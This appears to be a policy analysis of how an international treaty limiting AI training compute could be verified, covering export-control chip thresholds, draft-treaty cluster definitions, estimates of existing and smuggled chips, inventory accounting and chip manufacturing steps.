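MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Bit length is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 can do 494.5 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it does twice as many steps per second, so the score is the same.

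The other measure, performance density, is this score divided by the area of the processor in square millimeters (counting only parts made with modern, three-dimensional transistors). The H100's processor covers 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 19. A chip falls under the controls if it meets any row of this table:

| Level of control | Total processing performance | Performance density |
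|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

These numbers come from the February 2025 text of the list, and BIS's newest rule, from November 2026, still relies on that list. Without the density limit, a company could avoid the license requirement by splitting one large chip into several small ones. If Nvidia divided the H100's processor into four, each piece would score about 3,956, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19, so it would still need a license.

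BIS added the density test after Nvidia redesigned its products to fit the original rule. Under that 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips less than half as fast. Nvidia could legally sell it in China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 H800s.

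The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the definition a year later. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the new version dropped the link-speed test and added a density test so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining more, smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, with a density of about 2.9. It also replaced its best gaming card in China, the RTX 4090, which scored about 5,285, with a version that scored about 4,700.

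The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had very fast memory, which helps in running a finished model. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too. But in January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the near-automatic refusal of licenses for exports to China with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory that moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule's examples are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so the government seems to have set the limit just above a chip it was willing to let companies sell.

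With each redesign, Nvidia legally built the best chip the rule allowed. For an export policy this may be good enough, because Chinese developers got worse chips than American ones and had to spend more to do the same work. It would be a bigger problem for a ban, because the danger depends on total computation. About seven H20s do as much arithmetic as one H100, and a limit on each chip doesn't restrict how many a buyer may own. If the limit were lowered to solve this, it would cover gaming computers long before it covered every weak chip that could be usefully combined with others.

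Still, one practical advantage of a limit on each chip is that someone can check it without knowing where the other chips are. Under the January rule, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the exporter's figures. A treaty could use similar tests at factories and borders, even if it used a different limit to decide who needs inspectors.

### A limit on the group

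Scher and colleagues apply the legal limit to sets of AI chips. Their draft calls a set a covered cluster if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s (a combined score of 253,184 on the American measure) or more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same job over a network.

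Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so they would not be covered. Three such servers in one building would exceed it, as would a single cabinet of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which holds 72 chips. The draft lists every supercomputer as covered. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that, so ordinary people's computers would not count as one cluster just because they are online. They added the memory limit to make it harder to spread a forbidden run across many small sites.

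The number 16 comes from how long a group of that size would take to train something forbidden. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that a real training run achieves half the rated speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The arithmetic is then:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

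10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or 2 years

Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could therefore pass 10²² FLOP, the point at which the draft starts to require permission, in about a week without being monitored. Reaching the prohibited 10²⁴ would take two years of uninterrupted work, and the result would probably be out of date by then. Lower-precision arithmetic would be faster but would not reduce the counted total, because the draft counts every 8-bit operation in full.

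Scher and colleagues accept the gap at the lower limit. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared innocuous, and a hobbyist is unlikely to use that much by accident. They also wanted a limit that hardly any private person would reach, and sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. A small laboratory could own two eight-chip servers without being inspected, although it would still need permission for a run above 10²² FLOP. A laboratory with more chips would have to declare them. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, but smaller groups of chips are harder to find.

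The memory limit makes the draft stricter than its headline number alone would. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten of them are over the limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Seventeen of the 80-gigabyte version of Nvidia's older A100 are over it too, although they do only as much arithmetic as five or six H100s. A university department with a few aging servers could easily have that many. Scher and colleagues probably didn't mean to include such departments, and an annex could fix this by setting a higher memory limit for slower chips.

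American law has moved toward counting groups of chips as well. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million in combined processing performance. The same threshold applies to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. Several data centers count as one if their operators network them to share work and data as a unified whole.

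About 758 H100s have a combined score of twelve million, which is 47 times the limit for a covered cluster. On the assumptions used above, that many chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The November rule was not meant to prevent such a run everywhere, but a treaty like MIRI's based on existing American law would need a much lower number.

The November rule also exempts computing used only for recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or posts on social media. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the definition, which requires that companies design and use these systems exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting things to users. The exemption depends on how the chips are used, and they can be the same chips used to train a chatbot, so it works only if someone knows what the chips are doing.

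### How much training is too much

A limit on hardware has to be set together with a limit on training, because if treaty members prohibit small training runs, inspectors have to watch small groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from four proposals. The last column of the table below adds a calculation of how many H100s could reach the prohibited amount of training in 90 days, running at half speed on 8-bit numbers.

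| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Training monitored or licensed above (FLOP) | Speed prohibited above (FLOP per second) | Speed monitored or licensed above (FLOP per second) | H100s for a prohibited run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ | 10²² | None | 16 H100-equivalents | 130 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None | None | 1,300 |
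| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ | 130,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 130,000 |

The MIRI draft sets a stricter limit, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of models that existed before the agreement. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a license for any change that makes an existing model more capable, regardless of how much computation it uses.

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that a limit set too high could do far more harm than one set too low. They therefore chose a limit below the amount of training compute developers had already used, partly to leave a margin for better methods. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft would bar companies from training a similar model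 from scratch.

A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP is about three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Developers could keep making models of that scale and somewhat larger, which is reasonable only if such models will stay safe as methods improve.

Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues would allow a hundred times more again, because they want licenses for everything between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. If all went well, a regulator who studied each application would catch the dangerous cases. They disagree with MIRI mainly about whether a regulator could do that. If Scher and colleagues are right that no one can predict a model's abilities before training it, a regulator licensing a very large run would be guessing that it was safe. If they are wrong, their limit would prevent a lot of useful AI for little gain in safety.

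Both plans cap training at 10²⁷ operations, but they set different caps on speed. Aguirre's cap is 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. The cap proposed by Miotti and colleagues is 10¹⁹, or about 10,000 H100s. Computers running at Aguirre's cap would reach the training ceiling in 10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. At the lower cap they would need ten times as long, more than three years, and few companies would wait that long for one model. If the speed cap covers all the machines used for a run, the plan of Miotti and colleagues is in practice a good deal stricter than its training ceiling suggests.

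Chip speed also matters because a finished model can think faster or run as many copies at once when it has more hardware, and a limit on training doesn't prevent this. Anyone who mainly fears what large numbers of AI systems could do together has good reason to cap chip speed. The MIRI draft has no such cap because Scher and colleagues would stop development while they still consider the existing models safe to run.

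The last column of the table shows that lower compute limits are harder to verify. Around 130 H100s, which would fit in a few cabinets, could complete a run prohibited under MIRI's proposal in three months. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs one of the larger data centers in the world, or several smaller ones working together. The proposals that would be easiest to verify therefore also allow the most capable models.

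### Stopping production, switching off and destroying

A treaty could also allow AI chips built before the agreement and ban the production of new ones. Scher and colleagues suggest this only if inspectors generally could not track new chips. Otherwise, they would let factories continue because new chips have many harmless uses, but would halt production wherever inspectors could not track the output.

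A production ban would still need a definition of an AI chip, because factories would go on making processors for phones and laptops, and inspectors would have to check that none of these was an AI chip under another name. American law already has a similar test. If a factory makes an advanced chip for a designer that the government has not approved or authorized, it must presume that the chip is for AI data centers. Under the February 2025 text, the factory could rebut this by confirming that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). Chips without high-bandwidth memory get a higher allowance, 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The allowance rises because ordinary chips keep gaining transistors, and a fixed limit would eventually catch the chips in good laptops. The November 2026 rule narrowed how factories can rebut the presumption,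 depending on where the chip's designer has its headquarters.

Switching chips off is easier to verify, since a chip without power can't train or run a model. The MIRI draft requires this wherever inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are doing, and inspectors or other approved methods would keep confirming that the chips stayed off. Owners would lose the use of expensive hardware and any chatbots or medical research that relied on it, but could switch the chips back on once better checks were available.

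The draft does not require anyone to destroy working chips, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a world without them would have much more warning of a violation. Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working chip until inspectors have supervised its destruction and the treaty's technical staff have a certificate for it. Otherwise, owners could report chips as broken after moving them elsewhere. Nobody may salvage or resell a chip's parts without permission.

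In the longer term, a treaty could make a chip's legality depend on its design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends early work on chips that could run finished models but not train new ones, or that could do only selected AI tasks. If such chips existed and nobody could convert them to other uses, a treaty could allow any number of them, provided its members were worried only about training. This would not settle the status of the ordinary AI chips already in data centers.

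### Gaming cards, old chips and supercomputers

Consumer graphics cards are the most awkward case because so many people own them. American law exempts chips that score below 4,800 if their makers do not design or market them for data centers. Gaming cards above that score can qualify for an exception to the ordinary license requirement. These rules suit gamers, but the way a company markets a card doesn't limit how buyers can use it. A hundred gaming cards in a warehouse can train a model, though less conveniently than data-center chips, which have faster links and more memory.

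The MIRI draft counts computing capacity regardless of how a chip is marketed, so gaming cards would count too if someone collected enough of them. An RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's computing capacity, and 48 of them in one place would exceed the limit. Read literally, the definition could cover an internet café with 48 computers that each contain this card. Inspectors would presumably leave the café alone, but a treaty that relies on them to ignore its text is likely to cause disputes. The memory limit could also cover some desktop computers. In 2025 Apple sold a version of its Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes shared between the main processor and the graphics processor. If all of it counts as AI memory, three of these computers together would exceed the limit.

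The opposite danger is that people will buy cards in small numbers and combine them later. Scher and colleagues want governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and to notice new clusters, but not to register every chip. They expect few powerful chips to remain outside declared clusters. That may be right for H100s, but it is less obviously right for gaming cards, most of which are well below one H100-equivalent and would escape this monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis but warn that better hardware will let the same amount of computation run on them. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to do so. They would instead restrict AI research so that these machines never become dangerous.

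Older data-center chips pose a smaller problem. They are slow, and a group limit accounts for that by counting them in H100-equivalents. But they often lack the security features that newer methods of remote checking would need. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that equipment outside the chip, which measures quantities such as power use and network traffic, might be used instead, though they call it an open question whether this works in every case. Old chips also change hands more as their first owners replace them, so a register of chips would need constant updating.

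Scientific and military computers are few and large, so it is easy to tell whether they are over the limit but harder to decide what to do about those that are. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons so that the United States can maintain them without test explosions. It contains more than 40,000 AMD chips, each about as fast at AI arithmetic as an H100. On the assumptions used for the 16-chip example, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

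The MIRI draft makes no exception for machines like this, but it allows special treatment. At sites that matter for national security, the treaty's technical staff could rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. They could also restrict the chips to high-precision arithmetic. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while AI training works well with 16 or 8 bits, so a restricted machine would train models much more slowly. This would inconvenience the many scientists who now use AI alongside their simulations. An outright exemption would suit the weapons laboratories better, but it would give a government that wanted to cheat a legal place to do it.

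## Can the AI chips that already exist be found and counted?

Whichever definition negotiators chose, many millions of AI chips would already exist when inspections began. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central body that tracked these chips, only of public estimates that were often very uncertain. Better estimates have since given a fair idea of who bought the chips, but only a poor idea of where they are.

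### How many there are

The most complete public estimates come from *AI Chip Owners*, a database by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Koopmanschap and Barten use these to estimate that there are 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI names the companies that own 15.7 million of them and attributes another 1.12 million to China without dividing them among companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known firms and unidentified owners.

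Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the capacity sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million at that point, according to a New York Times figure quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

The difference between chips and H100-equivalents matters to anyone who has to count the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million of Nvidia's slow H20s, which come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, so China must own far more than 1.12 million chips. Newer chips each count for more than one H100. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, owned about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, which come to 852,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty would need the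 number of H100-equivalents to judge what the chips could do, and the number of chips to check that they are all there.

The 20 million figure is also out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would take the roughly 12 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2025 to about 31 million by mid-2026. Epoch AI also reports that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held, the total would be close to 50 million by the end of 2026.

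People outside the industry estimate these totals rather than counting chips. Epoch AI divides the revenue that Nvidia and other sellers report by estimated chip prices, then splits the result among buyers using company statements and analysts' estimates. This works well for the largest buyers. Nvidia has said that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

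It works less well for other owners. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity belongs to owners for whom no comprehensive breakdown exists. They include dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects in countries such as France and Singapore, and a few large users such as Tesla. CoreWeave publishes more about its chips than most companies do, but Epoch AI can still only estimate that it has between 507,000 and 534,000. That 27,000-chip range is about 200 times the number of chips that could finish, within 90 days, a training run prohibited under the MIRI draft.

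Honest mistakes can be larger than that. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April researchers found they had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. That is nearly as much as the whole stock attributed to China. Governments could count more accurately by ordering Nvidia to hand over its shipping records instead of inferring sales from its accounts.

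### Owners and addresses

Epoch AI's ownership data do not include the chips' locations. American companies often build data centers abroad, and the companies that train the best-known models mostly rent their chips. In early 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the hardware they used.

Epoch AI separately catalogs large data centers, which its researchers find through building permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that these facilities hold about 15 percent of the world's stock of AI chips. Outsiders can therefore identify the owners of more than three quarters of the stock but the locations of less than a sixth.

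The 15 percent figure understates what a government could find at home, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources. American officials could require Microsoft to disclose where its chips are, but a rival government could not.

Many chips are also not in a working data center. The 20 million H100-equivalents are chips that sellers had delivered, often to a firm that builds them into servers. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, and if it takes six months, about 12 million. Between a fifth and two fifths of the stock would then have been in warehouses, at server factories, on trucks or in buildings waiting for electricity. The 20 million also excludes Nvidia's own unsold inventory, worth $21 billion at the time. Inspectors who visited only working data centers would miss all of these chips.

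### The opening inventory

The MIRI draft has the most detailed plan for a first count. Within 120 days of the agreement entering into force, each state would have to find every covered cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility, and give the treaty's technical staff a register of the chips. The register would list the chips' type, number, location, any serial numbers, and the equipment that links them together. The state would then update it at least every 90 days.

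Large sites could mostly stay where they are. Scher and colleagues expect operators to convert existing data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities by adding security and tamper-evident equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips into a manageable number of shared sites. A state could not split a cluster to bring it under the limit or spread its chips over more sites than inspectors could cover. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international flights. The US government might have to use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes with compensation.

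Chips are easiest to lose track of while they are being moved, so the draft requires 14 days' notice of any transfer, even within one country. The technical staff would have to approve the transfer, and inspectors could watch it. For transfers between countries, both governments would also agree with the technical staff on the route and on who has custody at each stage. Governments could pay a small amount for broken chips to give owners a reason to hand them in for supervised destruction.

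Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors test a register by visiting each declared site and checking a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers. If 1 percent of the entries are false because the chips have gone elsewhere, checking 230 random entries gives inspectors a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 20 million. If one entry in a thousand is false, they need about 2,300 checks for the same chance. The identifiers must be hard to fake, however. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, the analyst Gregory Allen cited reporting that smugglers had already copied serial numbers to deceive inspectors. Sampling also cannot find chips that were never listed on the register.

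An appendix to the draft gives a timetable that starts with the largest clusters. The last column below shows how long the smallest cluster in each band would take to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP if it ran at half its rated speed.

| Clusters above (H100-equivalents) | Authorities register them by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
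| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The registration deadline for each band would fall shortly before the smallest cluster in it could finish a prohibited run. Larger clusters in the same band could finish one before the deadline. A cluster of 5,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two and a half days, but its owner would have until day 10 to register it. Several small clusters working together could also finish before their deadline.

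The order still makes sense, because a few very large sites hold most of the world's AI chips. The first-day deadline is realistic only if governments prepare for months beforehand. Scher and colleagues assume that states would already be tracking their own clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents. Companies could install cameras in advance, so inspectors would only have to check them. On the first day, inspectors would go to the biggest data centers mainly to stop anyone from taking chips out.

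The appendix's timetable leaves clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents until the second year, but the draft's treaty text gives states 120 days for all covered clusters. The appendix's timetable is probably closer to what authorities could manage. Scher and colleagues consider data centers with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They also admit that working in stages gives a state more time to hide chips.

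### Ways of finding the owners

Scher and colleagues rate each search method by cluster size. They rate it once for a government looking for chips in its own country and once for foreign inspectors checking on that government. These are the ratings for methods that rely on records and people:

| Method | For a government at home | For foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful at every size above the limit | Very useful at every size above the limit |
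| Sales records | Very useful down to 1,000 chips, less reliable below | Very useful at every size |
| Site inspections | Very useful down to 100, less reliable at 16 | Very useful down to 100, less reliable at 16 |
| Purchase and storage schemes | Very useful at 100 and below, less so at 1,000 | Somewhat useful at every size |
| Interviews | Very useful down to 100, less reliable at 16 | Somewhat useful at every size |
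| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful at every size | Very useful at every size |
| Sting operations | Very useful at 100 and below | Not used |
| Monitoring the black market | Very useful at 100 and below, less so at 1,000 | Very useful at 10,000 and below |

The ratings are the judgment of four researchers, and nobody has tested them in a real search. The high rating for mandatory reporting looks generous when foreign inspectors are the ones searching, because a government hiding chips will leave them out of its report. The report is still useful because it commits the government to specific claims, as detailed declarations did under START.

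Sales records are the best check on declared chip counts. Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and a few smaller firms sell nearly all AI chips, and a handful of companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo build them into servers. If the records show that a company bought 2,000 chips and it declared only 1,500, it has to explain the other 500. Foreign inspectors could check a limited sample of sales, so that companies would not have to show them every record. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government program has probably bought chips through a traceable channel at some point.

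But a chipmaker's records end with its first customer, and later sales may leave much weaker records or none. Each side would also have to rely on documents from the other side's companies. Epoch AI attributes all Huawei chips to Chinese customers as a group, with no breakdown. American inspectors would want to compare Huawei's sales with its suppliers' output, and China would have the same reason to check Nvidia's figures.

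Purchase schemes are meant for small owners, who are numerous and hard to trace. A government could buy their chips, or let them keep ownership and offer cheap electricity if they house the chips in a monitored building. This would probably attract university departments and start-ups with aging servers, but it would not attract anyone who wanted the chips for a forbidden run.

Interviews are useful because a data center needs many people, including builders, cooling technicians, equipment sellers and researchers. Domestic police can question anyone they choose. Foreign inspectors would get only a few interviews, as spot checks, and the people they interviewed would know that their own government was watching.

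Whistleblowers could tell foreign inspectors about sites that don't appear in any records. Scher and colleagues expect a good number of them, because governments would sign a treaty banning advanced AI only if many people feared it. They suggest that leaders could present reporting as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. But the many employees of the Soviet biological weapons program kept its scale secret for more than a decade.

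### Smuggled chips

Records are least reliable for chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a middle figure of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's.

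Epoch AI's researchers got these numbers by averaging two estimates. For the first, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, and the researchers assumed that each sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They then added an allowance for smuggling that bypasses these sellers, which gave about 700,000.

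The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. The researchers assumed that authorities and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 percent of it, with 25 percent as the middle value, which they chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases were all genuine, smugglers would have moved about 350,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 80 percent, and 2.8 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI says the evidence does not allow a confident choice between these rates.

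Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It calculated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, with a middle figure of 10 percent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate into 2025 and got a total of about 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI borrowed from the CNAS method for its count of sellers. An error in the CNAS assumptions would therefore affect all three estimates.

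Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an analysis which found that, in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' customs records often differ for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six, and the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An inspectorate could run the same comparison for any trade route if it had customs data from the countries at both ends.

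Criminal cases have also grown. In 2025, a plea deal by a company called Hao Global covered 1,776 H100s, and the case against another, ALX Solutions, involved about 1,600. In 2026 the US Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, for allegedly selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers through a front company. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China, and no court has yet tested the allegations. Allen also told Congress that journalists had found eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

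A treaty would have trouble accounting for chips smuggled into China because nobody knows how many there are. Selling them is legal in China, so their owners may be willing to report them to the Chinese government. But if Beijing declared 400,000 smuggled chips, Washington could not tell whether that was all of them, because 400,000 and 1.6 million are both plausible totals. American records would list many of these chips as sold to companies in Malaysia or Singapore. A promise not to punish anyone over chips declared in the opening inventory would probably make the declaration more complete, though American prosecutors might dislike it.

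### A balance sheet for chips

Once a register exists, inspectors can keep accounts for chips much as the IAEA does for nuclear material:

Expected stock = opening stock + new chips − certified destruction

Missing chips = expected stock − chips found

Suppose the world starts with 20 million declared chips, factories add 5 million during the first year, and owners destroy 300,000 under supervision. The expected stock is 24.7 million. If inspectors find 24.65 million, 50,000 chips are missing. If those are H100s and one group has all of them, it could use them to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours. The accounts for a single country would also add imports and subtract exports. Inspectors would keep separate accounts for each model, since a total in H100-equivalents could balance even if an owner had replaced many fast chips with a larger number of slow ones.

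A similar calculation has already raised concerns about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of 50,000 is suspicious, but some of the chips could have been in storage or on their way to a site, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Treaty inspectors would have the right to ask for an explanation and check it in person.

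The opening stock is the least reliable entry in these accounts. A 1 percent error in a count of 20 million chips is 200,000 chips. On the 90-day assumptions used earlier, a prohibited run takes from about 130 H100s under the strictest limit, MIRI's, to 130,000 under the loosest. A government with 200,000 uncounted chips as fast as H100s could break any of these limits. To rule that out, the opening count would have to be accurate to about 0.65 percent for the loosest limits and to about one chip in 150,000 for MIRI's.

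Much of an error of 200,000 chips would probably come from duplicate entries, scrapped machines and forgotten servers spread among thousands of owners, not from a single hidden project. The important number is how many missing chips one organization could gather. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that better tracing would probably leave around a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, though it is a very loose one.

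The yearly accounts would not reveal chips that a state left out at the start, just as yearly accounts did not reveal Iraq's secret uranium. Inspectors could instead use production records to work out how many AI chips had ever been made, subtract those on the register, and ask what happened to the rest. Some will have broken before the agreement began, and nobody will have a certificate to prove it. If 2 percent of 20 million chips had failed and been scrapped, a state with a hidden stock could claim that its missing chips were among those 400,000.

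The same percentage error also represents many more chips in American holdings than in Chinese ones. The five largest American owners hold about 14 million H100-equivalents, some of them abroad, so a 1 percent error is 140,000. China's known and smuggled stock comes to about 1.8 million, so a 1 percent error is 18,000. To keep the error to the same number of chips, Chinese inspectors would need a much smaller percentage error than American inspectors would. American inspectors, however, would have more difficulty knowing what total to expect.

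### Does the old stock stop mattering?

Some critics of trying to find and count existing chips point out that new chips will soon outnumber them. If total capacity keeps growing 2.6 times a year, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 will make up about 38 percent of the total after one year, 15 percent after two and less than 6 percent after three. These critics suggest that instead of searching for old chips, governments could monitor the factories and wait for the old chips' share to shrink.

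Scher and colleagues reply that what matters is the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. That is right for a treaty with a fixed training limit. A million hidden H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 minutes, and declared chips in other countries would not prevent that. The share would matter more if governments only wanted to stop anyone with hidden chips from getting ahead of lawful developers. But lawful developers would have to stay under the limit, so even a small hidden stock could put a cheat ahead of them.

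A better reason for patience is that chips wear out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales figures puts their typical lifespan at three to six years. IFP, an American think tank, reports that earlier generations of chips were used to train leading models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on chips of the H100's generation, although Nvidia had been selling a newer generation for about a year.

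These figures partly reflect business decisions, since owners replace working chips with newer ones that do more for the same electricity. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 chips during 2023 but will retire none in 2026, because customers still want the old ones. A secret project that could not buy replacements would have even more reason to keep its chips running until they broke.

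Suppose a state hid 200,000 H100s and half of those still working failed every four years. After 20 years it would have about 6,000. Those chips would need around five years to do a training run prohibited by a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, so failures would have removed most of the danger. They would need only about two days to reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, so under their plan the hidden chips would remain a danger for most of that time. The stock would shrink only if the state could not replace its broken chips.

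## How would new chips be followed from the factory to the data center?

A hidden stock of chips shrinks as chips wear out unless its owner can add new ones, so inspectors would need to know where every new chip goes. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking feasible today because a handful of firms control the main steps in making an advanced AI chip, and a treaty could halt production if tracking failed. These firms are easy to find, but accounting for everything they make as closely as the strictest training limits require is much harder.

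### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei design most of the rest. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC, which turns them into masks (plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip).

A chip factory, or fab, prints these patterns onto wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimeters across. Lithography machines use light to project each layer's pattern onto the wafer, other machines etch the surface or add material, and the process repeats for dozens of layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Each wafer takes around three months. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that most AI chips came from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants could run. Nvidia's newest chips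 use a later process, and TSMC now makes Nvidia processors in Arizona as well as Taiwan, so inspectors would have a few more plants to cover.

Meanwhile, memory makers stack thin memory chips and wire them together vertically to make high-bandwidth memory. In the next step, advanced packaging, a plant mounts the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a slab of silicon that carries the connections between them. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative that matches it in scale or reliability. Technicians then test the finished part, and manufacturers install it in servers.

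| Step | Main firms | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | Approved designs and their masks |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (all of them) | Machines, and the plant where each one stands |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC (around 90 percent of the most advanced processors) | Wafers started, finished and scrapped |
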